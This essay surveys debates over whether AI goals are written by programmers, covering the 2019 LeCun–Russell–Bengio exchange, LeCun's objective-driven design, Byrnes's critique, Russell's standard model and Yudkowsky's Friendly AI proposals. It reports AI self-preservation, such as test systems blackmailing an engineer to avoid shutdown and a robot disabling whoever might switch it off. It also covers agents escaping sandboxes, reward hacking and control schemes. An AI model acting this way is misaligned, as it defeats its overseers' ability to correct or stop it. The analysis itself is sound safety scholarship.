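"Don't Fear the Terminator" argued that people exaggerate the danger of an accidental takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. LeCun and Zador wrote that intelligence does not produce that drive "any more than horns do". When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Russell and Yoshua Bengio joined a long argument in the comments, which a LessWrong member later reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun's remark about a fantasy world and moronic objectives comes from this thread.

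The first commenter, Elliot Olds, said he had never seen LeCun answer the main argument, that a machine with the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown and try to gain power. Russell added a toy calculation in which a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee disables a person who might switch it off, even though it has no emotions or survival instinct. LeCun said he understood the argument perfectly well and gave several reasons why he thought it did not matter in practice.

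He first argued that once the coffee robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has any reason to preserve itself, and anyone can turn it off. Nobody in the thread answered this directly. It is true of a robot whose goal ends with the delivery, but Russell's example concerned what the robot does before then. It would also be hard to rely on in general, since Bostrom's agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could keep finding reasons to check its work.

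LeCun's main argument was that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms. He compared this to building a car without brakes. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, agreed that it would be odd to build a coffee robot that could kill people without giving it priorities to constrain it, though she called aligning machines with human values an unsolved research problem. Richard Mallah answered that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong economic reasons to sell AI before they get it right.

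Russell said that people were already building machines with the wrong objectives "all the time", and his main example was social media that selects content to maximize clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, because Facebook had stopped when the objective turned out to be wrong, and had already put it into a system that occupied billions of people for hours a day. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since bad side effects had emerged and people had dealt with them. Russell has the stronger argument about foresight, because the example shows that competent engineers do release systems with bad objectives. LeCun's reply shifts his argument from avoiding mistakes to correcting them.

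His argument about correction is more substantial. He said that societies have been fixing misaligned values for thousands of years by educating children and passing laws that govern people, companies and governments. He argued that machines should be easier to correct than people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while parents and lawmakers can only add rewards and punishments from outside. Near the end of the thread, he said he thought both sides agreed that nobody can foresee every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they also agreed that there should be an easy way to train minor parts of the objective by interacting with the machine. He thought they still disagreed about the chance of accidentally building a machine that had a bad objective, was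 too powerful to be safe and could not be modified.

That is a fair statement of the disagreement, but instrumental convergence predicts that such a machine would resist modification, and LeCun did not explain why his method of adding new terms would survive that resistance. Russell drew a comparison with oil companies, which he said pursue a fixed objective, profit, and have outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to restrain them. When LeCun said that existential threats have to be "explicitly designed as such", Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change. Bengio worried that people would have less warning and less time to react as systems become more capable, because the systems get better at exploiting the gap between their objective and what people intended, and each mistake does more harm.

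LeCun also proposed defences in case the safeguards failed. He argued that a superintelligent machine's size and physical needs would leave it vulnerable to attack, as people are to viruses. A second machine, designed only to neutralize the first, would defeat it with similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones. Zador added that a robot that was not all-powerful would take a great risk by killing people, because they might retaliate. An all-powerful robot would have endless harmless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch.

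Russell answered that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the outcomes he is trying to prevent. This seems right. Zador's argument gives a reason to think a robot is less likely to kill in order to stay on, but no reason to think it would let people turn it off. Russell called the idea of armed protector robots terrifying. LeCun said he had in mind something more like a police force with authority only over AI systems. Bengio pointed out while summarizing the debate that the protectors could also have badly aligned values.

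In the most technical exchange, LeCun responded to Bengio's remark that some future AI might defeat people's attempts to set its objective. LeCun suggested that equally capable AI systems could then set it, and compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images or other data while a second, the discriminator, learns to judge them. Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased. If the discriminator stays fixed while the first network keeps optimizing against it, the first network ends up producing a single kind of output that happens to score well. This is a problem for any plan that relies on a learned objective, because a strong enough optimizer will find outputs that the objective wrongly scores highly.

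LeCun also replied to the claim that power is useful for almost any goal by saying that such instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hard-wired ones. Otherwise, he argued, orangutans, which are not social animals, would try to dominate others too. Orangutans are poor evidence for this. An orangutan may fail to seek power because it cannot plan far enough ahead for power to be useful, and the argument is about systems that can plan that far.

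He also thought the discussion was premature, because nobody had even the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine with any real intelligence. Russell answered that one need not know how a future system will work to see that making it better at pursuing a wrong objective is a problem. LeCun replied that engineers trained the systems of 2019 in advance to optimize an objective, and that the systems then carried out their task without regard to that objective, so they could not depart from their original behaviour on their own initiative. He said that machines that invented new strategies for reaching an objective existed only in games and simple simulations, and that they learned too inefficiently for the real world.

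LeCun's description of the systems of 2019 shows that he did not think a training objective ends up inside the trained machine. Yet he and Russell spent the thread discussing future machines that would pursue the objective their makers had chosen. Neither raised the possibility that training might give a machine a different goal from the one its makers trained it on. LeCun objected to scenarios that left out safeguards and, in his final list, to the assumption that a machine's objective would be fixed. He did not dispute that people would write the machine's basic objectives, because he expected them to do so and thought this would make it safe.

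Bengio took a middle position in 2019. He said it was unclear whether people could handle misaligned values, but reasonable to think they would be able to in future. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell would not. He has since moved much closer to Russell's view. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he says he should have seen the most serious risks earlier and calls on companies to stop developing ever more capable systems.

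### LeCun's objective-driven machine

LeCun had said in the Facebook thread that autonomous systems would need a trainable part in their objective, so that their handlers could teach them to behave without rewriting code. In 2022 he published a design for such a machine, first in outline in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* and then in the position paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". The design is only a sketch, but it specifies where the goals would be and who would put them there.

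The machine predicts the results of its actions before it takes them. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and an actor module proposes a sequence of actions. A world model, which has learned how the world behaves, predicts the state that would follow each action. A cost module then gives each predicted state a number that measures the machine's "discomfort". In slides for an April talk, LeCun (2022) writes s[t] for the state at step t, a[t] for the action, and C(s[t]) for the cost. The world model predicts s[t+1] from s[t] and a[t], and the actor adjusts the actions to make the total C(s[0]) + C(s[1]) + … + C(s[T]) as small as it can. The machine carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again.

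The cost has two parts. Engineers hard-wire the first, the intrinsic cost, which plays the role that pain, hunger and pleasure play in animals. LeCun's suggestions include a high cost for damage, extreme heat or low battery power, and a low cost for standing up, exploring something new, talking to people or perceiving joy in someone nearby. The second part, the critic, learns from experience to predict future intrinsic cost. A robot with a half-full battery has no low-battery cost yet, but the critic could learn that walking away from the charger leads to one. According to *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), notes that set out LeCun's proposal, changes in the critic correspond to the influence of culture, norms and other people.

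LeCun's machine therefore has more of a programmed goal than Bostrom's paperclip maximizer. People write its basic drives (authorship) and put them in one identifiable module (explicitness), and the drives never change (fixity). The machine lacks singleness because it has many drives, although it adds them into one number, which it minimizes.

In 2019 LeCun said on Facebook that AI would be easier to control than people because engineers could modify its intrinsic objective directly. It is surprising, then, that in the 2022 paper he says the intrinsic cost must be immune to learning and to outside modification, so that the machine does not drift toward bad behaviour. He may mean only that nobody should change it while the machine is running, which would still let engineers fix the next version. The paper also allows another module to adjust the cost for different tasks. But protecting the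 intrinsic cost from interference conflicts with keeping it open to correction, and he does not explain how the design would do both.

The critic also seems unlikely to do the job LeCun wanted from a trainable part, because it only forecasts the intrinsic cost. People could teach a robot not to steal by scolding it, but only if something in the intrinsic cost already made scolding unpleasant, and the robot would then have a reason to avoid getting caught. LeCun had likewise said that human laws produce good behaviour as a way to avoid punishment, and that such instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hard-wired drives. By his own account, then, the machine's good behaviour would have to come mainly from the intrinsic cost.

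### Byrnes's criticism

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argued that nobody knows how to write that part. Byrnes works full-time on a similar problem and shares many of LeCun's assumptions about what future AI will look like. He objects that LeCun's paper offers only a few phrases about how to make the machine kind, and that the drives it does describe would make the machine dangerous.

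He argues that the suggested drives for hunger, pain and curiosity would each give a machine a reason to gain control over its own situation, through charm or deception if necessary. A machine that wants to avoid hunger has a reason to make sure that people can't withhold electricity from it, one that wants to avoid pain has a reason to make sure that they can't hurt it, and a curious one has a reason to avoid depending on them for interesting things to do. Leaving these drives out would not solve the problem, he says, because curiosity may be essential for the machine to learn at all, and useful motives such as wanting to design a better solar cell have the same effect.

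LeCun could reply that people also feel hunger, pain and curiosity, and most of them make decent colleagues. Byrnes answers that people have other innate motives, including friendship and kindness, and that people who lack these do not become kind just because others treat them well. So the machine needs drives of that sort as well, and the paper's suggestion is to reward it for company, praise and other people's joy. Since the paper does not say how a machine would measure joy, Byrnes works out one way to do it:

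1. Record video from the robot's cameras while it moves around.
2. Pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby humans are feeling joy and whether any human is in pain.
3. Combine the ratings into one score, with pain counting against it.
4. Train a neural network to predict the score for any frame, freeze the network, and install it in the intrinsic cost.

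He then imagines the robot strapping people into beds and giving them endless heroin, so that they thank it deliriously for every dose. The robot has company, praise and joyful humans, and no one is in pain, so the scene could get a nearly perfect score. Byrnes does not claim that this particular disaster would happen, but he sees no strong reason to rule out things like it. The network has to score scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to evaluate plans unlike any the machine has tried. Both will make errors, and because the planner searches for plans with unusually good scores, it will tend to find the ones they overrate. For instance, the robot might discover that a film of happy people with strange textures scores higher than real happy people, and then try to stop anyone from turning the film off.

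The heroin story resembles the dopamine drip that Pinker calls self-refuting, but it needs neither of his premises. The robot can fully understand that people would hate to live like this, because its understanding of people is in its world model, while its drive is toward a high score. Its designers did think about safety, since they added the network to make the robot care about people. They might also have tested it in every situation they could safely set up.

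In Byrnes's version, "hard-wired" means only that the engineers froze this part of the machine. They wrote the five questions and chose the weights, but the network learned from examples what counts as joy. A machine could therefore have an explicit, unchangeable goal that no one wrote out in full.

Byrnes concludes that the problem is unsolved but may be solvable, since some mechanism in the human brain produces kindness. He thinks LeCun is better qualified than most people to work on it, but objects to treating it as a detail to work out later. He says that if someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species and had only a few vague sentences on how to make it care about people, everyone would want that question settled before the rest of the project continued. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the architecture that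 might address his objections.

### LeCun's position since 2023

In the interview with TIME, given while he was still at Meta, LeCun described the safeguards as strict limits. Engineers would hard-wire the objectives so that the system could not produce output that broke its guardrails, and designing the guardrails would be roughly like writing laws. A strict limit has an advantage over a penalty because other objectives can't outweigh it. But the machine still has to recognise which plans would break the limit, and Byrnes expects errors in that kind of judgment.

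LeCun gave more detail in August 2025, after Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI. Thubron reported in *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts* that LeCun called this a simplified version of his own long-standing proposal, "objective-driven AI". The system would be able to act only toward objectives that people gave it, subject to guardrails. The two most important guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, with many simpler ones underneath, such as not running people over. A rule against running people over is fairly easy to state and test, but submission and empathy, which he relies on for a machine cleverer than its makers, are much harder.

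LeCun left Meta late in 2025 and is now trying to build systems of this kind at his own company, AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he hopes these systems will anticipate the outcomes of their actions, make plans and perhaps eventually reach human-level intelligence. In 2019 he dismissed the argument as premature because no one had a design for such a machine. If his company succeeds, that reason will no longer apply, and the machine will be the type Omohundro had in mind.

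None of this has changed LeCun's view of the danger. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reported that, in a lecture in Paris that September, he rejected existential scenarios and said large language models are too limited to lead to human-like intelligence. Forlini's Fortune interview with him, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), appeared two weeks later. By November he was attacking Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on a different subject. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reported that he accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers of freely downloadable models to stay in control.

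LeCun's comments on recent incidents with AI agents bear more directly on the 2019 debate. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reported that LeCun blamed the agents' behaviour on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain a running program. In Seoul on 12 October he said that the incidents had mainly exposed faults in existing safeguards, and that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risk, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026). This fits his old view that people find faults and fix them, but it fits less well with his confidence that nobody would build the car without brakes. If his diagnosis is correct, some of the best-funded engineers in the world ran capable agents with safeguards that did not work. LeCun could fairly answer that none of those agents was superintelligent,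 and that engineers learn to build good safeguards by finding out which ones fail.

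## Russell's claim that AI is built on fixed objectives

Stuart Russell, who argued against LeCun in the 2019 Facebook debate, accepts more of the critics' description than most classical authors do. He agrees that people supply the objectives of AI systems, and thinks this is what is wrong with how the field builds them. But he does not think people write the rest of the machine by hand.

### Wiener's warning

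The idea goes back at least to Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener wrote that anyone who uses a machine that acts too fast for people to interfere should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. He also compared such machines to the literal-minded magic of "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death.

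Much of the article concerns machines that learn, although out of context this passage sounds like a warning about programmers who write bad instructions. Wiener rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He described programs that choose a move in checkers by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and how freely the pieces can move. From time to time, a learning program stops playing and uses the record of past games to work out which weights best fit the games that ended in a win. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. People had chosen the factors, and the rules of checkers defined a win, but the machine had found the weights itself.

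Wiener thought someone might well use a learning machine to decide when to push the button in a future war. It could not learn from real wars, so it would have to practise on war games. If the rules for victory in those games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the country's survival. The machine in this example learns everything it knows about fighting, and the fault is in the scoring rules that people gave it.

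### The standard model

Russell calls this arrangement the "standard model", a phrase he borrowed from physics. A review by AI and Faith quotes his short version: "We build optimizing machines, we feed objectives into them, and off they go." Russell and Norvig (2020) gave a fuller definition in the fourth edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, in which a rational agent acts to achieve the best outcome it can expect, and the objective that people provide defines what counts as best.

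The general form is a problem of maximization. A policy is a rule that picks an action, given what the machine has observed. The designers supply a reward function, which gives a number to each step, and a procedure then looks for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[ r[0] + γ·r[1] + γ²·r[2] + … ]

Here r[t] is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over everything that might happen if the machine follows the policy, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

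Reinforcement learning fits this form directly. In chess, the reward could be 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for every other move, and the machine learns from experience which positions tend to lead to wins. In control theory, engineers minimize a cost, which is equivalent to maximizing a reward with the opposite sign. The cost for a car's cruise control might be the square of the gap between its actual speed and the speed the driver chose, added up over the whole journey. In supervised learning, the designers supply labelled examples and a loss, which measures how wrong an answer is. The task has only one step. For example, the machine sees a photograph, and its "action" is to name what is in it. If the loss is 1 for a wrong name and 0 for a right one, maximizing expected reward means making as few mistakes as possible.

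The formula does not require people to write any of the machine's knowledge or behaviour. AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at Go in 2017, explores a tree of possible moves. As Russell explained in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), deep neural networks select which branches it explores and evaluate the resulting positions. People decided that the program should try to win without writing any of those evaluations themselves.

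In the same testimony, Russell said that people either feed objectives into machines "or specialize them for particular objectives". He counts both as the standard model. A navigation app is an example of the first, since it takes in a destination and searches for a route to it. A photograph classifier is an example of the second, since a loss shaped it during training, but the finished program need not contain the loss or anything like it.

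On the six claims, the standard model comes out as follows:

| Claim | Does it hold in the standard model? |
|---|---|
| Authorship | Yes for the objective, but not necessarily for knowledge or behaviour |
| Singleness | No, since one number can combine many aims |
| Fixity | Yes, while the machine is running |
| Explicitness | Yes for the designers; inside the machine, only if it consults the objective as it runs |
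| Literalism | Yes, in that it optimizes what people specified and not what they meant |
| Coherence | Yes as an ideal, though limited computing power keeps real machines short of it |

Russell and Norvig use a self-driving car as an example of the standard model. A car with safety as its only goal would never leave the garage, so its designers have to weigh progress toward the destination against the risk of injury, the annoyance of other drivers and the comfort of the passengers. Russell and Norvig worry that the designers will get this balance wrong or leave something out. Pinker's complaint about machines with a single goal therefore doesn't apply to the standard model as such.

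In Russell's account, an intelligent machine can still take its objective literally. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that a program could not be clever enough to subvert society to achieve its goals without understanding the trouble it was causing people. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of *Human Compatible*, Russell replied much as Bensinger had replied to Loosemore, that the machine might understand the trouble and not care. His reason is that a reinforcement learning algorithm accepts any reward, just as a self-driving car accepts any address, and improving the car's driving does not make it refuse addresses that are divisible by 17. He concluded that for engineers who work within the standard model, the orthogonality thesis is "just a given".

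That is a good argument about machines that take their objective as a separate input. It is less conclusive about a machine that learned its aims and knowledge in the same training, because nobody can replace its aims without changing anything else. Orthogonality could still be true of such a machine, but showing this would require a different argument.

### Click-through as evidence

Russell presents the standard model as a description of what engineers already do. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) writes that almost all current AI systems are built on it, and that economists, statisticians and operations researchers work in the same way. His favourite example of the harm is the social-media algorithm that engineers design to maximize clicks and that learns by itself to manipulate users. It could get more clicks by finding posts that suit each user, but also by changing the user. Someone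 with more extreme tastes is probably easier to predict, so an algorithm that gradually makes people more extreme will collect more clicks later on.

In 2019 Russell wrote that this was already happening, "with disastrous consequences for democratic systems". In his 2023 testimony he cited theoretical analysis, simulations and common sense as evidence, and said that secrecy at the companies made large-scale experiments impossible. LeCun confirmed in the Facebook debate that his company once maximized clicks, but the evidence about what such systems learned to do is weaker.

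Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) told a similar story about YouTube, whose algorithm aimed to maximize viewing time. One researcher reported that videos about jogging led her to videos about ultramarathons. The article introduced the problem by blaming "the lines of code that animate these machines" for lacking nuance and omitting caveats. Programmers had chosen the quantity to maximize, and Russell's claim requires no more than that, but the article's wording could easily lead a reader to conclude that they had written out how the machine should behave.

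Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about the objective. In what he calls an assistance game, a robot has to get a person what she wants without knowing at first what that is. It starts with a range of guesses and revises them as it watches what she does. Suppose the robot estimates that its plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to her. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0. If it lets her switch it off first, and she does so only when the plan is bad, the expected value is 5, so it has a reason to leave the switch alone. A robot that was certain of its objective would have no such reason. The uncertainty helps only if the robot can still learn something from her, and Russell accepts that people often act against their own preferences, as when a chess player who wants to win makes a losing move. People also have to write part of the goal, because they must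 specify that the robot's job is to satisfy her preferences and how it should treat her behaviour as evidence of them.

### Revised objectives and trained machines

Russell and Norvig agree that engineers constantly revise objectives, which is an obvious objection to the word "fixed". When a system runs in a laboratory or a simulator, they write, a bad objective has an easy cure: "reset the system, fix the objective, and try again". They think this stops working once capable systems act in the real world, where a bad objective does harm before anyone can correct it, and a more intelligent system does more harm.

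A company can replace its recommendation algorithm every month while each version's objective stays fixed for as long as that version runs, so frequent revision doesn't show that Russell has misdescribed the machines. It does show that a fixed objective is dangerous only if the makers are also unable to step in, or too slow. Wiener thought they might be too slow. Russell adds that a superintelligent machine would try to stop anyone from switching it off, so his argument relies on instrumental convergence as much as on the standard model.

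A more serious objection is that a trained machine may not pursue the objective set by its training loss, as with the robot vacuum that covers its bin sensor with a sock. The loss specifies which policy training looks for, one that scores well on average, but not how that policy works internally. A navigation app avoids this problem because it uses the destination every time it plans a route, whereas a trained network may contain no stated objective to use in this way.

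When Russell described in *If We Succeed* how machines might take control, he did not allow for a machine acquiring an unintended aim through training. He wrote that the dangerous objectives would be "ones that we ourselves have inserted", and he dismissed the idea that a machine would become conscious and spontaneously generate its own objectives. But a machine can acquire an unintended aim through training without becoming conscious. His expectations about the technology may explain the omission. In the same essay, he thought it likely that over the next decade the field would move away from training whole systems end to end and return to building them from separate parts with clear meanings, using deep learning mainly to connect those parts to raw perceptual data. The objective could be one of the parts in such a system.

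### Mitchell's reply

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticized the idea of inserted objectives in 2019, just after Russell published an opinion piece in the New York Times. According to The Lowdown Blog (2019), Russell wrote in the piece that machines "have no objectives of their own", so people have to give them some. He also asked what would happen if a superintelligent climate system tasked with restoring carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels decided to reduce the human population to zero.

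Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, replied that Russell had underestimated how tightly the parts of intelligence depend on one another. She argued that emotions, desires and a sense of self cannot easily be separated from the rest of a human mind. She thought a machine with general intelligence would take many decades or even centuries to build. If one were ever built, she argued, its objectives would not be easy to "insert", because they would develop together with its other abilities as a result of being embedded in human society and culture. Its common sense, values and social judgment would temper how it pursued them.

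She also thought that Russell and Bostrom were imagining an unlikely hybrid, as flexible as a person but still as fast, precise and programmable as a computer. She cited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". People have no direct access to their neurons for adding up a grocery bill, and a thinking machine might have no better access to its arithmetic circuits. She admitted she could not prove that general intelligence comes with human limitations.

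Mitchell described Russell's position fairly, since he had used the word "insert" himself. She may be right that a machine's objectives will grow out of human culture without anyone writing them, but her further claim that they will be good doesn't follow. Swindlers and tyrants also grew up in human society, and many of them had excellent social judgment. Her argument counts against the climate system, whose makers give it one number to restore and whose plan ignores everything else people value. It counts less against a machine that has absorbed human ambitions, the kind Russell was warning about by 2023.

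### Goals acquired by imitation

In his July 2023 testimony, Russell began with the standard model as usual. The objectives that machines pursue, he wrote, are "of course, provided by us". Later in the same document he said that large language models "may be forming their own objectives", and that nobody had a way to find out what they were. He explained how this could happen:

1. Training teaches the model to imitate human language, in which every word reflects somebody's decision to choose it.
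2. People often choose their words to achieve something, such as selling a product, winning an election or persuading someone to marry them.
3. A model that imitates those choices well may learn the goals behind them as separate "modes", much as it learns separate languages from mixed text.
4. Something in a conversation then activates one of the modes, and the model starts choosing words that serve that goal.

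His example was "Sydney", an early version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine. In a long conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose, it kept declaring its love and urging him to leave his wife, even when he tried to talk about garden rakes. Russell interpreted this as a "marry me" goal that the conversation had activated. A model that had only learned what such declarations look like could have produced the same text, so the example illustrates his hypothesis but is weak evidence for it.

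The acquired goals would differ from a supplied objective in that nobody would have written them, there would be many of them, and they need not be consistent. Russell suggested that a model might try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat while persuading another that it is a hoax. The goals would not be explicit either, because the principles on which these models work internally are, he said, impenetrable. He thought this was worse than a badly specified objective, since with a bad objective people at least know what the machine is trying to do.

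Five months later, his wording had changed slightly. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, prepared for a Senate forum, Russell (2023) wrote that people "typically" provide the objectives, and that developers train language models "not to achieve specific objectives but to imitate humans". He expected this training to give the models human-like objectives, but said nobody could determine what those were or when something might activate them.

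Russell has since become much more confident. He told Sinha in *‘AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct’* that AI systems are acquiring human-like objectives and pursuing them "for themselves". According to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he told a conference in November 2026 that researchers had tried to build rational agents from the late 1950s until about 2020, and then "started just imitating human beings". A second Hindustan Times report of the talk, *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct*, quotes him as saying that AI systems "have objectives of their own". Seven years earlier, he had written the opposite in the New York Times.

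His explanation of self-preservation has changed too. In 2019 he said that a machine would resist being switched off because it could not then achieve its objective, not because it "wants to stay alive". At the conference he said that AI systems have a "very strong self-preservation instinct", which they picked up by imitating people. His evidence was a set of tests in which systems searched the email of the engineer responsible for switching them off, found evidence of wrongdoing and blackmailed him. These tests show that the systems will act to avoid shutdown, but not why. A system with a task to finish would have the instrumental reason he gave in 2019, and both reasons could contribute.

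The standard model still applies if it is meant to describe training. A language model learns by minimizing a loss that people chose, its error in predicting the next word, and Russell and Norvig count minimizing a loss as an instance of the standard model. People also supply part of the objective later in training, when they rank the model's answers and the system learns a measure of quality from the rankings. The familiar problem of a badly chosen objective arises here. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, Russell says this kind of training makes chatbots tell users what they expect to hear, even when it is false.

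However, the standard model's account of what the finished machine is trying to do no longer covers everything Russell is worried about. In his later view, developers can choose every part of the training objective and still not know the machine's goals. He still supports his remedy, and told ERR that an AI system should never be entirely certain of its objective. But an assistance game assumes that the robot's makers have already given it the job of satisfying someone's preferences. Russell told the Senate in 2023 that he saw no obvious way to fix the core problems of learning by imitation without abandoning the idea that language models in their present form are a good route to general-purpose AI.

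## Goals written by programmers in early Friendly AI work

Russell came to accept that a machine might learn goals nobody gave it. The critics' best support comes from older texts by Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute, who wrote at length about how to design a machine's goals. In 2001, Yudkowsky expected to lead the institute's attempt to code such a machine.

An author might describe a programmer writing an AI's goal for at least three reasons: to predict how people will build AI, to propose how they should build it, or to make some other point easier to see through a simplified story. If the first very powerful machines get their goals from training, a prediction of hand-written goals was wrong, but a proposal for them might still have been good advice that nobody took. A simplified story fails only if its lesson doesn't apply to trained machines.

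### The goal system of *Creating Friendly AI*

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to design a machine that would benefit people and keep doing so while it rewrote its own code. He distinguished supergoals, which the machine seeks for their own sake, from subgoals, which it seeks because it expects them to lead to a supergoal. Friendliness was to be the only supergoal. The machine would improve itself only because a more capable Friendly machine could do more good. He called it a mistake to make self-improvement a second supergoal, since the programmers themselves want it only as a means.

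Friendliness was a name for something complicated, although it looks like the single programmed goal that Pinker objects to. In Yudkowsky's working version, the machine was not to cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, and was to try to fulfil people's requests. He thought that drawing up such content was the least important part of the job. It mattered more that the machine could learn what Friendliness was, and most of all that it would want to learn. He thought that with a good enough design, the programmers might in theory need no formal account of ethics and could simply answer the machine's questions about real and imagined cases.

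Yudkowsky also warned readers not to take his diagrams as pictures of the machine's code. A box labeled "Fulfill user requests" might stand for "a complex of memories and abstracted experiences". This counts against Loosemore's description of a machine in which each symbol stands for one identifiable thing, although Yudkowsky said his ideas were not "neural networks" either.

He worried mainly that the programmers would get the goal wrong. A machine certain of its supergoals would resist any correction to them, for the reason Omohundro and Bostrom later gave, so he looked for a design that would accept correction.

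He called his solution external reference semantics. It depends on how the machine represents what it is trying to do, and he compared three possibilities:

1. It tries to achieve whatever its memory holds under the name "Friendliness". It can then succeed by storing something easier there.
2. It tries to achieve a particular description of Friendliness. It has no reason to swap in an easier goal, but it will also resist programmers who want to improve the description.
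3. It tries to achieve real Friendliness, and treats the description as its best estimate so far. It can then accept corrections, because a correction helps it find out what it was after all along.

In the third design, the machine treats what the programmers type as evidence about the goal. Yudkowsky gave an example in which the machine is 90% sure that an action is Friendly, and a programmer then types that it is not. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the action is Friendly in 90,000, and the programmer objects by mistake in only 9 of those. The action is unFriendly in the other 10,000, and the programmer objects in 9,000 of those. The objection is therefore correct in 9,000 of the 9,009 worlds where the programmer makes it, so the machine becomes 99.9% sure that the action is unFriendly. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that one typed sentence can overturn a confident belief if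 the machine thinks false objections are very rare.

The design also gives the machine a reason to keep learning from people. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the current description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has only an 81% chance of being Friendly. The machine can improve those odds by learning more, so cutting off the people it learns from would be a mistake. Russell's robot leaves its off switch enabled for a similar reason, and Yudkowsky had the basic idea 18 years before *Human Compatible*.

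Yudkowsky saw two problems with it. First, if a machine's goals merely have adjustable numbers attached, it may care only about whatever adjusts the numbers, such as keystrokes, even if the numbers are called probabilities. Second, the machine trusts its programmers partly because they told it they were trustworthy. He thought this circularity was not fatal, since the machine can check how often their statements turn out to be true. But if it ever has an independent reason to suspect them, their reassurances will not help.

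Yudkowsky illustrated the need for this with four short dialogues in which a programmer tells a machine to love its mommy and daddy. The first machine decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. When he objects that this isn't what he meant by love, it answers, "So what?" The second takes his satisfaction as its real goal and plans to rewire his brain, a problem that came up again in the argument with Loosemore. The third accepts the correction but has already transformed the Midwest. The fourth has the same absurd idea but checks with him before acting.

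The dialogues are exaggerated for comic effect and are partly about literalism, since each machine starts from a bizarre reading of a simple sentence. But the first machine causes a disaster because it has no reason to care about the explanation, which is the point Bensinger made in 2013. Elsewhere Yudkowsky wrote that a real Friendly AI should be sensitive to its programmers' intentions, including their intentions about its independence from them. He hoped it would eventually take its values from what nearly all people share, so that different teams of programmers would end up with the same machine.

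*Creating Friendly AI* proposes that programmers write the architecture explicitly, supply some starting beliefs, and then teach the machine, which has to learn much of the content of its goal. The programmers therefore only partly write the goal, and Yudkowsky designed the system so that its goal would not be fixed.

### A procedure in place of a list

Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky wanted programmers to decide even less about values. The paper starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for something that includes what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

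The proposal applies this idea to everyone:

1. The machine learns about people, perhaps in as much detail as the state of their brains.
2. It works out what each person would want with more knowledge, more time to think and more of the character that he or she wishes to have.
3. It includes the effects people would have on one another as they developed.
4. It looks for wishes on which these imagined people strongly agree. Where the answers are too scattered or contradictory, it does not guess.
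5. It asks whether people would want a different procedure, or no such machine at all, and replaces itself or shuts down accordingly.

Yudkowsky wrote that parts of the essay were out of date within two days, including the rules on how much agreement the machine would need before it acted. He still wanted the programmers to write only the "initial dynamic", the procedure that starts the process. He expected them to code it and tinker with it over years. But he also thought nobody could write it as an ordinary program, and that they would have to teach a generally intelligent AI to carry it out.

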